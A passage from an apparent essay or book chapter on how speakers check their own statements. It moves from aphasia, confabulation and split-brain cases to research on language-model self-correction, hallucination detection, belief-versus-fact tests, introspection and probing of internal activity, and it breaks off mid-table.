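K.C. seemed to understand little of what other people said, so he is a poor test of whether someone can miss errors in his own speech that he would catch in another's. Other patients are better tests. Jane Marshall, in *Therapy for People with Jargon Aphasia*, describes a woman, RMM, who spoke in invented words, never tried to correct them, and often became angry when people failed to understand her. Yet she scored over 90 percent on tests of telling similar sounds apart, telling real words from invented ones, and matching spoken words to pictures. She also closely monitored her writing, which was slow and effortful. She knew words well enough to recognize her errors, but she didn't use that knowledge while she was talking.

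The patient in *Lack of Error Awareness in an Aphasic Patient* (Maher and colleagues, 1994) noticed more of his errors on tape than while speaking, and still more when the recorded errors were the examiner's. In *Attention and Anosognosia*, Shuren and colleagues (1995) describe another man who missed his errors as he spoke but could detect them in a recording. They think he lacked the attention to speak and listen at once. That can't be the whole explanation for the first man, because he noticed more of the examiner's errors than his own even when he was only listening to recordings.

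It also doesn't fit CM, a patient in *Why Does Monitoring Fail in Jargon Aphasia* (Marshall and colleagues, 1998). He noticed his invented words when repeating speech but mostly missed them when naming pictures, although he had to speak and listen in both tasks. Naming, unlike repeating, requires a speaker to get from a meaning to a sound. CM then had six hours of therapy on the meanings of 40 words. Afterwards he named no more pictures correctly, but he was better at judging whether he had named them correctly, almost entirely for the words he had practised. So a person's checking can improve while his speech does not, though CM's checking improved through work on what the words mean.

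Recovery can also make speech emptier. Eaton, Marshall and Pring (2011), in *Mechanisms of change in the evolution of jargon aphasia*, tested a man called TK eight times over 21 months. As his naming improved, he tried to correct himself more often and refused to answer more often. But he used a narrower range of words to describe pictures over time. They also recall a patient from 1969 who, over a year of interviews, gradually stopped inventing words and relied instead on vague pronouns, using 18 in the first interview and 238 in the eleventh. He may have been giving up content to avoid error, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did when mistakes were heavily penalized.

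### Sixty-four people after a stroke

Single patients can be very unusual. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, studied 64 people with aphasia after a stroke in the left half of the brain. The participants named pictures, and the researchers counted an error as detected if the person said something like "no, not that" or tried again. On average, people detected 40 percent of their errors. Those who named more pictures correctly were no better at noticing the errors they did make. (The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

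Among the 57 people who had brain scans, Mandal and colleagues found one region where damage was associated with poor error detection. It was in the left frontal lobe and included part of the outer surface and a large area of white matter, the fibres that connect different parts of the brain. This result seems to come mainly from errors of sound. People who missed those errors also tended to speak in shorter phrases and to do worse on measures of mental control. Errors of meaning, such as "cat" for "dog", matter more to truthfulness, and people who missed them tended to do worse at matching spoken words to pictures. Missing them was not associated with damage at any particular site, but that analysis could include only 29 people and could easily have missed a real effect.

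The scoring also leaves some doubt because it could not distinguish people who noticed an error and let it go from people who never noticed it. Nobody had asked the participants to point out their errors, and a shake of the head did not count. People who find speaking hard have more reason to let an error go. However, the frontal result for sound errors held after a correction for how much each person said at a time.

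All of this concerns the check against intention. K.C. could very probably recognize a chair, and "cark" does not express a false belief about chairs. It isn't a false statement either, since nobody can say what would make it true.

### The psychiatrist who left to see her patients

Patients who confabulate speak in well-formed sentences, but what they say is often false. They don't intend to deceive, and *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* mentions the term "honest lying" for this. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery burst in her brain. Convinced that she worked at the clinic, she kept leaving therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files, sure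 that the court was expecting her.

The psychiatrist's belief came from real memories and had been roughly true for much of her life, but she had no sense that it was out of date. She also had plenty of evidence against it. She was being treated in a hospital, and when she went to find her patients, they were not there. None of this changed her mind for long. Access to evidence helps a speaker, human or artificial, only if the evidence can make the speaker revise.

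Schnider's test for this problem uses the same set of pictures in two runs. Some pictures come up again within each run, and the person has to pick out these repeats. In the first run, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. In the second run, all the pictures look familiar, so the person has to distinguish those seen a few moments ago from those seen only in the first run. Healthy people do this easily. Patients like the psychiatrist wrongly call more and more pictures repeats, while other patients with equally severe memory loss do no worse than in the first run. When confabulating patients recover on this test, they also stop confabulating.

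Schnider explains the results by a filter in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes:

1. Something brings a memory to mind.
2. After 200 to 300 milliseconds, the filter signals if the memory does not belong to the present.
3. After 400 to 600 milliseconds, the person recognises what the memory is.
4. If damage has silenced the filter, every memory seems to be about now, and the person may act on it.

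The timings come from recordings of healthy people's brain activity. Schnider thinks the signal is very old and that animals use it to abandon a habit that no longer brings a reward. Even sea slugs can learn this way. In support, Schnider cites an experiment in which patients predicted which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused past and present learned to do this as well as other patients with amnesia did, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

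If Schnider is right, healthy people do have a check between memory and speech, and losing it does great harm. But this check differs greatly from the test in step 1 of the five-step argument. It acts before the person knows what she is remembering, so it can't be comparing a statement with its meaning. People also share the mechanism with sea slugs, so it presumably doesn't require a grasp of truth conditions.

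### Rival explanations of confabulation

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that confabulating patients do not make something up when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, although they have a gap there like everyone else. This is evidence against the old idea that patients invent things to cover embarrassing gaps in their memory. It matters for the comparison with the Haifa students because it suggests that such patients can still hold back when nothing comes to mind. They go wrong when something comes to mind and feels true, much as "Sydney" does to people asked to name Australia's capital.

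A related proposal is that confabulations are wishful, improving on the patient's real situation. A patient's belief that they are a working psychiatrist fits this proposal, but other patients have confabulated about dark and unpleasant things. Schnider also found no link between a tendency to fill gaps and the kind of confabulation that patients act on. Motives may still help explain which false idea a patient settles on.

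Other researchers, including Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, attribute confabulation to faults in how patients search their memories and check what they find. This account is much closer to Koriat and Goldsmith's model and closer to what step 1 describes. Gilboa and colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's test and a test of telling very similar pictures apart, which suggests a broader fault in checking. Schnider replies that the two tasks produce different electrical signals in healthy brains, though both abilities may be damaged in some patients. The two accounts may also cover different patients. Schnider claims to explain only those who act on their false ideas, and few of those who merely confabulate in conversation have a faulty filter.

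### The chicken claw and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When he then pointed to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The experimenter asked why, and he said, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken", and added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

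Gazzaniga infers that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up reasons for a person's actions without knowing the real causes. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* stresses that the patient could have said "I don't know" but did not.

Much has been inferred from this answer, and the patient, P.S., was unusual. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, in *A Divided Mind*, call him the first split-brain patient with extensive language in both hemispheres. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers have studied only a small group of these patients, whose operations differed, and that their hemispheres are less isolated than textbooks say. Patients can report aloud that something has appeared on the left, and where. When they say they saw "nothing", they may mean that they couldn't identify it.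 Information may also cross by deeper routes that surgery leaves intact, or one hemisphere may pick up cues from tiny eye or face movements that the other has caused. P.S.'s left hemisphere may therefore have had more information than the story assumes, though evidently not enough for him to mention snow.

Even on the usual reading, P.S. may not have lost a check. His explanation fit everything his left hemisphere had seen, and people do use shovels to clean chicken coops, so it would have passed a check against stored knowledge. He lacked the evidence that would have contradicted it, and any sign that evidence was missing. People can do something similar without surgery, as when Lind's Swedish speakers, misled by what they heard through their headphones, explained a mistake they had never made.

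### What a lesion can show

Strokes and burst arteries destroy whatever happens to be nearby, so a patient may lose knowledge as well as the check on it. A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to tell these losses apart. Let q be the share of a person's candidate answers that are right, and h and f the shares of the right and the wrong ones that she gives. Then

accuracy = q·h / (q·h + (1 − q)·f)

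Suppose that before a patient's illness, 80 percent of the answers that come to her mind are right (q = 0.8), and her check passes 90 percent of the right ones (h = 0.9) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (f = 0.3). Then 92 percent of what she says is right. If damage destroys only her check, she says whatever comes to mind, and her accuracy falls to 80 percent. If it spares the check but damages her memory, so that q drops to 0.5, her accuracy falls to 75 percent. Listeners would find her unreliable in both cases. Koriat and Goldsmith's two-round quiz would separate the two losses, because the round in which she must answer every question measures q directly.

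The location of brain damage is also an uncertain guide to where checking happens. Several bundles of fibres run through the region that Mandal and colleagues identified, so damage there can disrupt signals between other regions. Schnider says that only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal damage stay confused for long, and that nearly all of those recover, some after many months. Either the filter has a backup or other parts of the brain can learn to replace it. Doctors also tend to publish surprising cases, which makes clear-cut cases look more common than they are.

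Despite these problems, the cases give step 1 some support. RMM understood words well and still missed her own errors, so catching them must take more than understanding. The psychiatrist's case is the best evidence on step 2, and it supports the weak reading. Schnider observes that such patients' actions sometimes fit reality and sometimes don't, depending on which memory comes up. Without the filter, a person could still be right about where she was born or who wrote *War and Peace*, because the old answers are still correct, but she would be wrong about what day it is, where she is and whether anyone is waiting for her.

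## Experiments in which language models check their own answers

A stroke that removes a person's ability to check their statements usually removes other abilities too. Researchers who work with language models can instead add a check and leave everything else unchanged. They ask a model questions, have it review its answers, ask the questions again, and compare how often it was right before and after the review.

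### Reviews that made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models of the time check their own first answers without telling them whether those answers were right. One test used school arithmetic problems, and the other used multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

| Model | Arithmetic: first answer | Arithmetic: after two reviews | Common sense: first answer | Common sense: after two reviews |
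|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every score fell. Three of the models answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions and could be chance, but the losses of 25 points or more are too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the review, and none raised a score.

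Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that some had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7 percent. The rule prevents a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and each further round of review shows that the last answer was wrong.

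It is harder for a review to help than it may seem. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that a review corrects a wrong answer, and w the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

which is higher than a only if r/w is greater than a/(1 − a). GPT-4 started at 95.5 percent in arithmetic, so it had to be 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A model could be quite good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still do worse after a review. Llama 2 has less of an excuse, since a ratio of 1.6 would have been enough.

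Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave GPT-4 puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it rejected that solution, for up to 15 rounds. This lowered its score on the colouring puzzles from 16 to 2 percent. When the program judged the solutions instead and reported only "right" or "wrong", the score rose to 38 percent.

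When GPT-4 judged colourings itself, it could not tell correct ones from incorrect ones. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 incorrect ones, so it was slightly more likely to accept a colouring if it was wrong. It was a better judge in the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, accepting 79 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. But reviewing its own work didn't help it solve more of these puzzles either. It solved 3 percent with review and 5 percent without.

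Stechly and colleagues counted puzzles solved, which corresponds to what Koriat and Goldsmith call quantity. A check can make a speaker more truthful without raising quantity, as it did for the Haifa students. If 5 percent of GPT-4's solutions are right and it offers only those it accepts, at the rates above, about 29 percent of the solutions it offers will be right. That is still poor, but nearly six times better. On the stricter measure of puzzles solved, only the planning puzzles about stacking blocks improved, from 40 to 55 percent.

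### Training on problems with checkable answers

All of these models date from 2023. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, on problems whose final answers a program can check. A widely used method called GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
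3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive results more likely, and those in attempts with negative results less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If the model is right more often when it writes "Wait, that can't be right" and starts again, training makes it do this more often, without anyone having to show it how to correct itself.

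*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark study, suggests that this has changed the effect of an extra review. It found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning problems, but that reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. One would expect this if reasoning models already do much of their checking before they answer. The accuracy gains don't directly contradict Huang and colleagues, because some of the methods in the benchmark use outside help or further training.

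*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites the 2023 result as showing that contemporary models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. But the result covers only four models, all of which predate reasoning models. The paper has stronger support for its claim that systems meant to improve themselves still rely on external tests to tell whether a change was an improvement.

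### The same error in two places

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

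The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 percent of the user's errors and 20 percent of its own has a blind spot of 75 percent. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without reasoning training on trivial questions, school arithmetic and harder mathematics, and found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent.

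Habits learned from training texts seem to explain much of this. Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait" and "However" in the texts that developers use to train models to answer questions. The typical text in ordinary collections has none, since people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. The typical text has 30 in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the inserted error removed most of the blind spot. The next table gives the share of problems that models got right after an error in their own reply.

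| Model without reasoning | Unaided | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5% | 79% | 89% (reasoning on) |

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Nearly all the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of checking rather than the facts it needed for the test.

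The finding resembles that of the experiment in which people rejected their own arguments once they believed somebody else had written them. The models' case is less clear because an error in the user's message also comes at the point where a reply is due, while an error in the model's own message comes in the middle of a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears.

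Every answer in the benchmark is also wrong, so in the terms used above it measures r but not w. It can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which was the main problem in 2023. Outside the benchmark, people rarely insert errors into a model's reply. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as a user's errors, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

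The test is hard to repeat on newer closed models because most of their developers don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still relies on the 2025 figures, and notes that nobody has explained formally why producing a token should make a model less able to detect that the token is wrong.

### Errors that rewording corrects

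Tsui's method works only if the experimenter can plant an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead study errors that models make on their own, and test whether a model can answer the same question correctly when it is reworded. The models answered factual quiz questions without looking anything up.

For each question, they prepared 30 rewordings that gave no extra hints. They combined these with several instructions about how to answer and five settings for how the program picks tokens, such as the temperature. If the model got the original question wrong, they labelled it as follows:

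- The error is a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer under any of these conditions.
- It is expressed uncertainty if the model never gives the right answer but says at least once that it is unsure or doesn't know.
- It is a confabulation if the model never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt.

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, because readers get no warning of either. They took the first term from the question about Moses and the ark, which people get wrong even though they know the story. They took the second from neurology but use it for errors caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge, whereas real memories misled Schnider's psychiatrist.

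Researchers in the field rarely make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 lead authors of such papers. All but one said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had.

They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the methods only the original questions. The table shows the average results for the seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty. In the lower half of the table, one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

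| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | Detectors' miss rate | Correction rate after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No invitation to express doubt* | | | |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 36% | 30% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| *With the invitation* | | | |
| Semantic illusion | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Confabulation | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 31% | 0.4% |

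The methods were best at flagging answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, where readers have little need for a flag. They missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation. The methods varied so much that the smaller gaps in miss rates mean little, but the gap in correction rates is large and consistent. Of the 14 methods, only those that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 percent. Methods that used the model's internal signals detected confabulations better than those that relied on its written output.

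One might object that confabulations resist correction by definition. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods did not have access to the rewordings, and that methods that don't use rewording show the same gap. This answers only part of the objection, because some methods have the model answer again under slightly different conditions, which is close to what the labelling test does.

A more serious doubt is that some of the errors labeled semantic illusions may reflect partial ignorance rather than knowledge the model failed to use. A single right answer is enough for the label. For a typical question of this kind, Gemma gave the right answer to 17 percent of the rewordings and Llama to 13 percent. Someone who had narrowed the answer down to six or eight possibilities and guessed at random each time would do about as well. Even with ten equally likely possibilities, 30 independent guesses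 would include the right one 96 percent of the time.

Even when the model has the right knowledge, it may not be able to use it. The experimenter knows which of the 30 answers is right because he has the answer key, and the same help made the early self-correction results look so good. A model that reworded the question itself and chose the most common answer would often be wrong.

The shift from confabulation to expressed uncertainty is not enough to refute the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that "I'm not sure" reflects nothing inside a model. When the instructions allowed it, the models expressed doubt at least once on most of the questions they could never answer. But a model with a 30 percent chance of writing "I don't know" on each try, whatever the question, would have a 97 percent chance of writing it at least once in ten tries. Settling the point would require knowing how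 often the models expressed doubt about questions they could answer, which can't be determined from the three labels.

Kim and colleagues checked that the labels were stable on three more models, Phi-3, Phi-4 and the larger Gemma 3 27B, but tested the 14 methods only on the first two, which are small by current standards. A larger model should know more of the answers, but it is unclear how its remaining errors would divide between the two kinds of hallucination.

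### A falsehood that fills the gap

Many tests of whether models notice missing information leave out a fact that the question needs. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked what happens if the question supplies that fact without support. A word problem says that Jones has 14 items but gives no price. If the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that the problem contains no financial information. If it begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers 42.

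Madiraju calls the added birthplace inert, because nobody can calculate with it, and the added price actionable. The problem supports neither addition. Madiraju tested four models, from Google's Gemma 4 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on 150 problems per condition. The smallest Gemma model said that the question was unanswerable 85 percent of the time when the addition was an inert detail about a person in the problem, but only 55 percent of the time when it was actionable. For the largest, the rate fell from 91 to 79 percent. Madiraju concludes that whether a model checks depends partly on whether it has enough information to produce an answer (sufficiency), even when the source gives no more support for that information (validity).

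That description is sensible, but the models may not have made a mistake. If a friend asks, "Given that apples cost $3 each, what do 14 cost?", the cooperative reply is $42. Madiraju accepts this, and notes that the instructions never told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question. The behaviour becomes dangerous when the unsupported fact comes from a faulty search result or another program, because facts from those sources shouldn't be accepted as stipulations.

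A second experiment avoids this difficulty, though it used only the smallest model. Madiraju gave the model partly worked solutions in which a number had been either deleted or replaced with a wrong one. The model could have found the wrong number by going back to the problem. When the change came late in the working, it reached the right answer 98 percent of the time after a deletion but only 35 percent of the time after a replacement. Across all the replacements, early and late, it pointed out the wrong number in about a third of cases. So the model worked out missing numbers again but usually didn't do the same for wrong ones.

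Confabulating patients and the Haifa students similarly coped better with not knowing an answer than with a wrong answer that came readily to mind.

The pattern did not hold when Madiraju asked the models to judge whether a finished solution followed. They passed 78 to 99 percent of the solutions that lacked a necessary step. The largest model objected to an invented fact in 29 percent of cases and to a missing step in only 5 percent, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted. A missing step may be harder to notice because the judge has to work out what should be there, though a judge might also reasonably pass a solution whose missing step is obvious.

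Telling a model to check does not reliably fix its errors. Madiraju had the smallest model label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and it also correctly rejected contradictory questions less often. This test covered only one instruction and one small model. The largest of the four models has 26 billion parameters, and the gap shrank with size within each family, so these results may not apply to the largest current models.

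### When checking for truth gets in the way

Models sometimes check whether a statement is true when they aren't supposed to. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built KaBLE, a test of whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. They collected 500 true statements, wrote a slightly altered, false version of each, and turned the 1,000 statements into 13,000 questions of 13 types. Some questions ask whether a statement is true, while others ask whether somebody believes it or whether James knows that Mary knows it.

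In one type of question, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that" about the same statement. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not the statement is true. The 15 models, from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, answered yes 92 percent of the time when the statement was true but only 54 percent of the time when it was false. When the user professed to believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, GPT-4o replied that it could not determine whether the user believed this. The models did better when the false belief was a third person's, answering correctly 81 percent of the time.

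In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this type of question with 18 different expressions and ten open-weight models, including some from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. The gap between true and false statements varied greatly with the wording.

| The user says | Accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that ..." | +50 points |
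| "I am certain that ..." | +49 points |
| "I believe that ..." | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that ..." | −14 points |

The models often seem to answer whether the statement is true rather than the question they were asked. This would also explain why the gap reverses for doubt. If the user seriously doubts something true, a model that is checking the statement may answer "no" because there is nothing to doubt. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. When they checked the facts in their reasoning, they were right about users' false beliefs 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when they didn't. For the four positive verbs, telling the models not to check raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48 to 81 percent, and telling them to check lowered it to 37 percent.

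KaBLE counts in the models' favor on step 3 of the five-step argument. It is at least as good evidence there as it is for the conclusion people have drawn from it, that models can't distinguish belief from fact. A system whose output did not respond to truth would do equally well on true and false beliefs. These models respond to truth even when it is irrelevant, much as people in Richter's spelling task were slowed down by false sentences they had no reason to check.

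A cautious defender of step 3 could say that the models respond to how familiar a sentence is, since the altered statements are less likely to occur in ordinary text. That explanation can't be ruled out, and the same question arises about the brain's response to the statement that Dutch trains are white. But responding to familiarity would still be a crude check against stored knowledge, and it would usually be right. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, so these results don't show whether those models still make the mistake.

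### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

Privileged access means knowing your own states in a way that other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you can usually tell whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat. Several researchers have argued that language models lack privileged access. If they are right, a model that judges its own answer does nothing that another model couldn't do.

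Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict which questions in a broad multiple-choice exam it would get right. They also trained another company's model, Qwen2.5-72B, to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 percent. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted better than Llama, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

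The first comparison is weak evidence about self-knowledge because neither predictor did better than someone who predicted "right" every time, who would score about 78 percent, the share of the exam Llama gets right. Another result from the same work is more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer by Llama 3.1 8B, it rated the right one higher 89 percent of the time. Its ratings were also a far better guide to whether Llama3-70B's answers were right than Llama3-70B's own confidence was.

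*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that two models may fail on the same questions. An outside model can then predict the other's mistakes from its own difficulty with the questions, which could hide any special information the other model has. The fairest test would use questions on which the two models disagree.

Other experiments ask models directly about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than a nearly identical model's judgments would be expected to. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether they had written a sentence at a high or a low temperature. They did no better than chance,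 or than other models judging the same sentence. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting.

Some evidence points the other way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. However, the difference might come from how the two models are built, and the first model showed this advantage only after special training.

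Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard by requiring a model to represent its own states as well as be affected by them. In an earlier experiment, Claude models had detected when researchers altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues could not access those models, so they ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. The models often reported that someone had altered their internal activity on these trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

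If a warning stops a speaker from giving a wrong answer, it makes no difference to the listener whether the warning came from inside the speaker. An outside judge can even be better, because it is more independent of whatever produced the mistake. A teacher who has marked a pupil's work for a year, for example, may know better than the pupil which sums to check. People may not have privileged access when they judge their own answers, either. Singh and colleagues note that they may rely on cues such as familiarity.

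Privileged access could still help with a one-off error, such as an unlikely token drawn at random, that a record of past answers wouldn't predict. Such access matters most when the statement is about the speaker. To choose honestly between "It is raining" and "It must be raining", a model, like Anna, has to keep track of how it reached its answer. If it wrote out the inference first, it can reread that text without privileged access, as anyone else can.

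## Measurements inside language models

A model's written output is only part of the evidence about what information it tracks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also record every number the network computes while producing an answer, and they can change those numbers more precisely than anyone can change activity in a human brain.

### Reading the activity and changing it

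For every token of the text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, which researchers call its activity at that point. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, and each list contains 5,376 numbers. A probe is a small formula that researchers fit to these lists in order to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. If h is the list, a simple probe has the form

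P(right) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = w·h + b

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. Researchers record h for thousands of answers they have marked right or wrong, choose the weights that best reproduce the marks, and test the formula on answers they held back. The weights define a direction, and activity further along it gets a higher score.

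If a probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the model may make no use of it. A mechanic can estimate a car's speed from the noise of the engine, yet muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car down. To find out whether some activity affects what a model does, researchers have to intervene by changing it and watching the output. They have several ways to do this:

- Patching copies the activity at one point from one run of the model into another.
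- Ablation replaces the activity with an average over many questions, so that it carries no information about the current one.
- Steering adds a direction to the activity, such as the average difference between confident and unconfident answers.

### A signal that can disagree with the answer

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 percent as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40 percent. At a temperature of zero, it answers "Sydney". If its confidence comes from the same probabilities, repeated checks will still give "Sydney" the higher score. Neuroscientists call this a first-order system, because one signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate signal used to evaluate the completed answer, and this signal can be stronger for "Canberra". People do something similar when they can't recall a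 name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a purely first-order system can't conclude that it has made an error. This is slightly too strong for questions with many possible answers, since a leading answer with a probability of 30 percent is probably wrong. But the system would have nothing better to offer. To find out which kind of system a language model is, they put Gemma 3 27B through three steps:

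1. Gemma answers a trivia question at a temperature of zero and chooses one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt shows Gemma the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is correct.
3. A further prompt adds Gemma's verdict and asks for the correct answer.

Because the temperature is zero, random sampling can't explain a better second answer. Over 7,227 questions, accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks differed from simple text matching on 16 percent of the second answers, which were often long. Gemma confirmed 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong ones it had confirmed. About a third of these changes produced the right answer.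 Gemma must have changed very few right answers to wrong ones, or the overall gain would have been smaller.

If Gemma gave only the answers it confirmed, about 82 percent of them would be right. The Haifa students gained far more by withholding answers, but they were also much stricter. Judging from the averages, those who recalled their answers and faced the lower penalty gave about four in five of their right answers and one in five of their wrong ones. That makes their d′, the measure of discrimination that Higham uses, about 1.7, compared with 1.67 for Gemma. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the students had money at stake. Still, Gemma seems to have been about as good as the students at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the main difference seems to be that it accepted almost every answer.

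Kumaran and colleagues then looked for signals that predict which errors Gemma will reject. They focused on the line break right after the answer in the second prompt. Each token's activity can depend only on the text up to that point, so activity at the line break can't reflect the later request to verify. The table covers wrong answers only. Each figure is the chance that the signal correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, such as one error that Gemma rejected and one that it confirmed. Guessing would score 50 percent.

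| Signal | Which errors Gemma rejects | Which changed answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 48–53% | 52% |
| Stated confidence | 70–74% | 52% |
| Activity at the line break | 89–96% | 61% |

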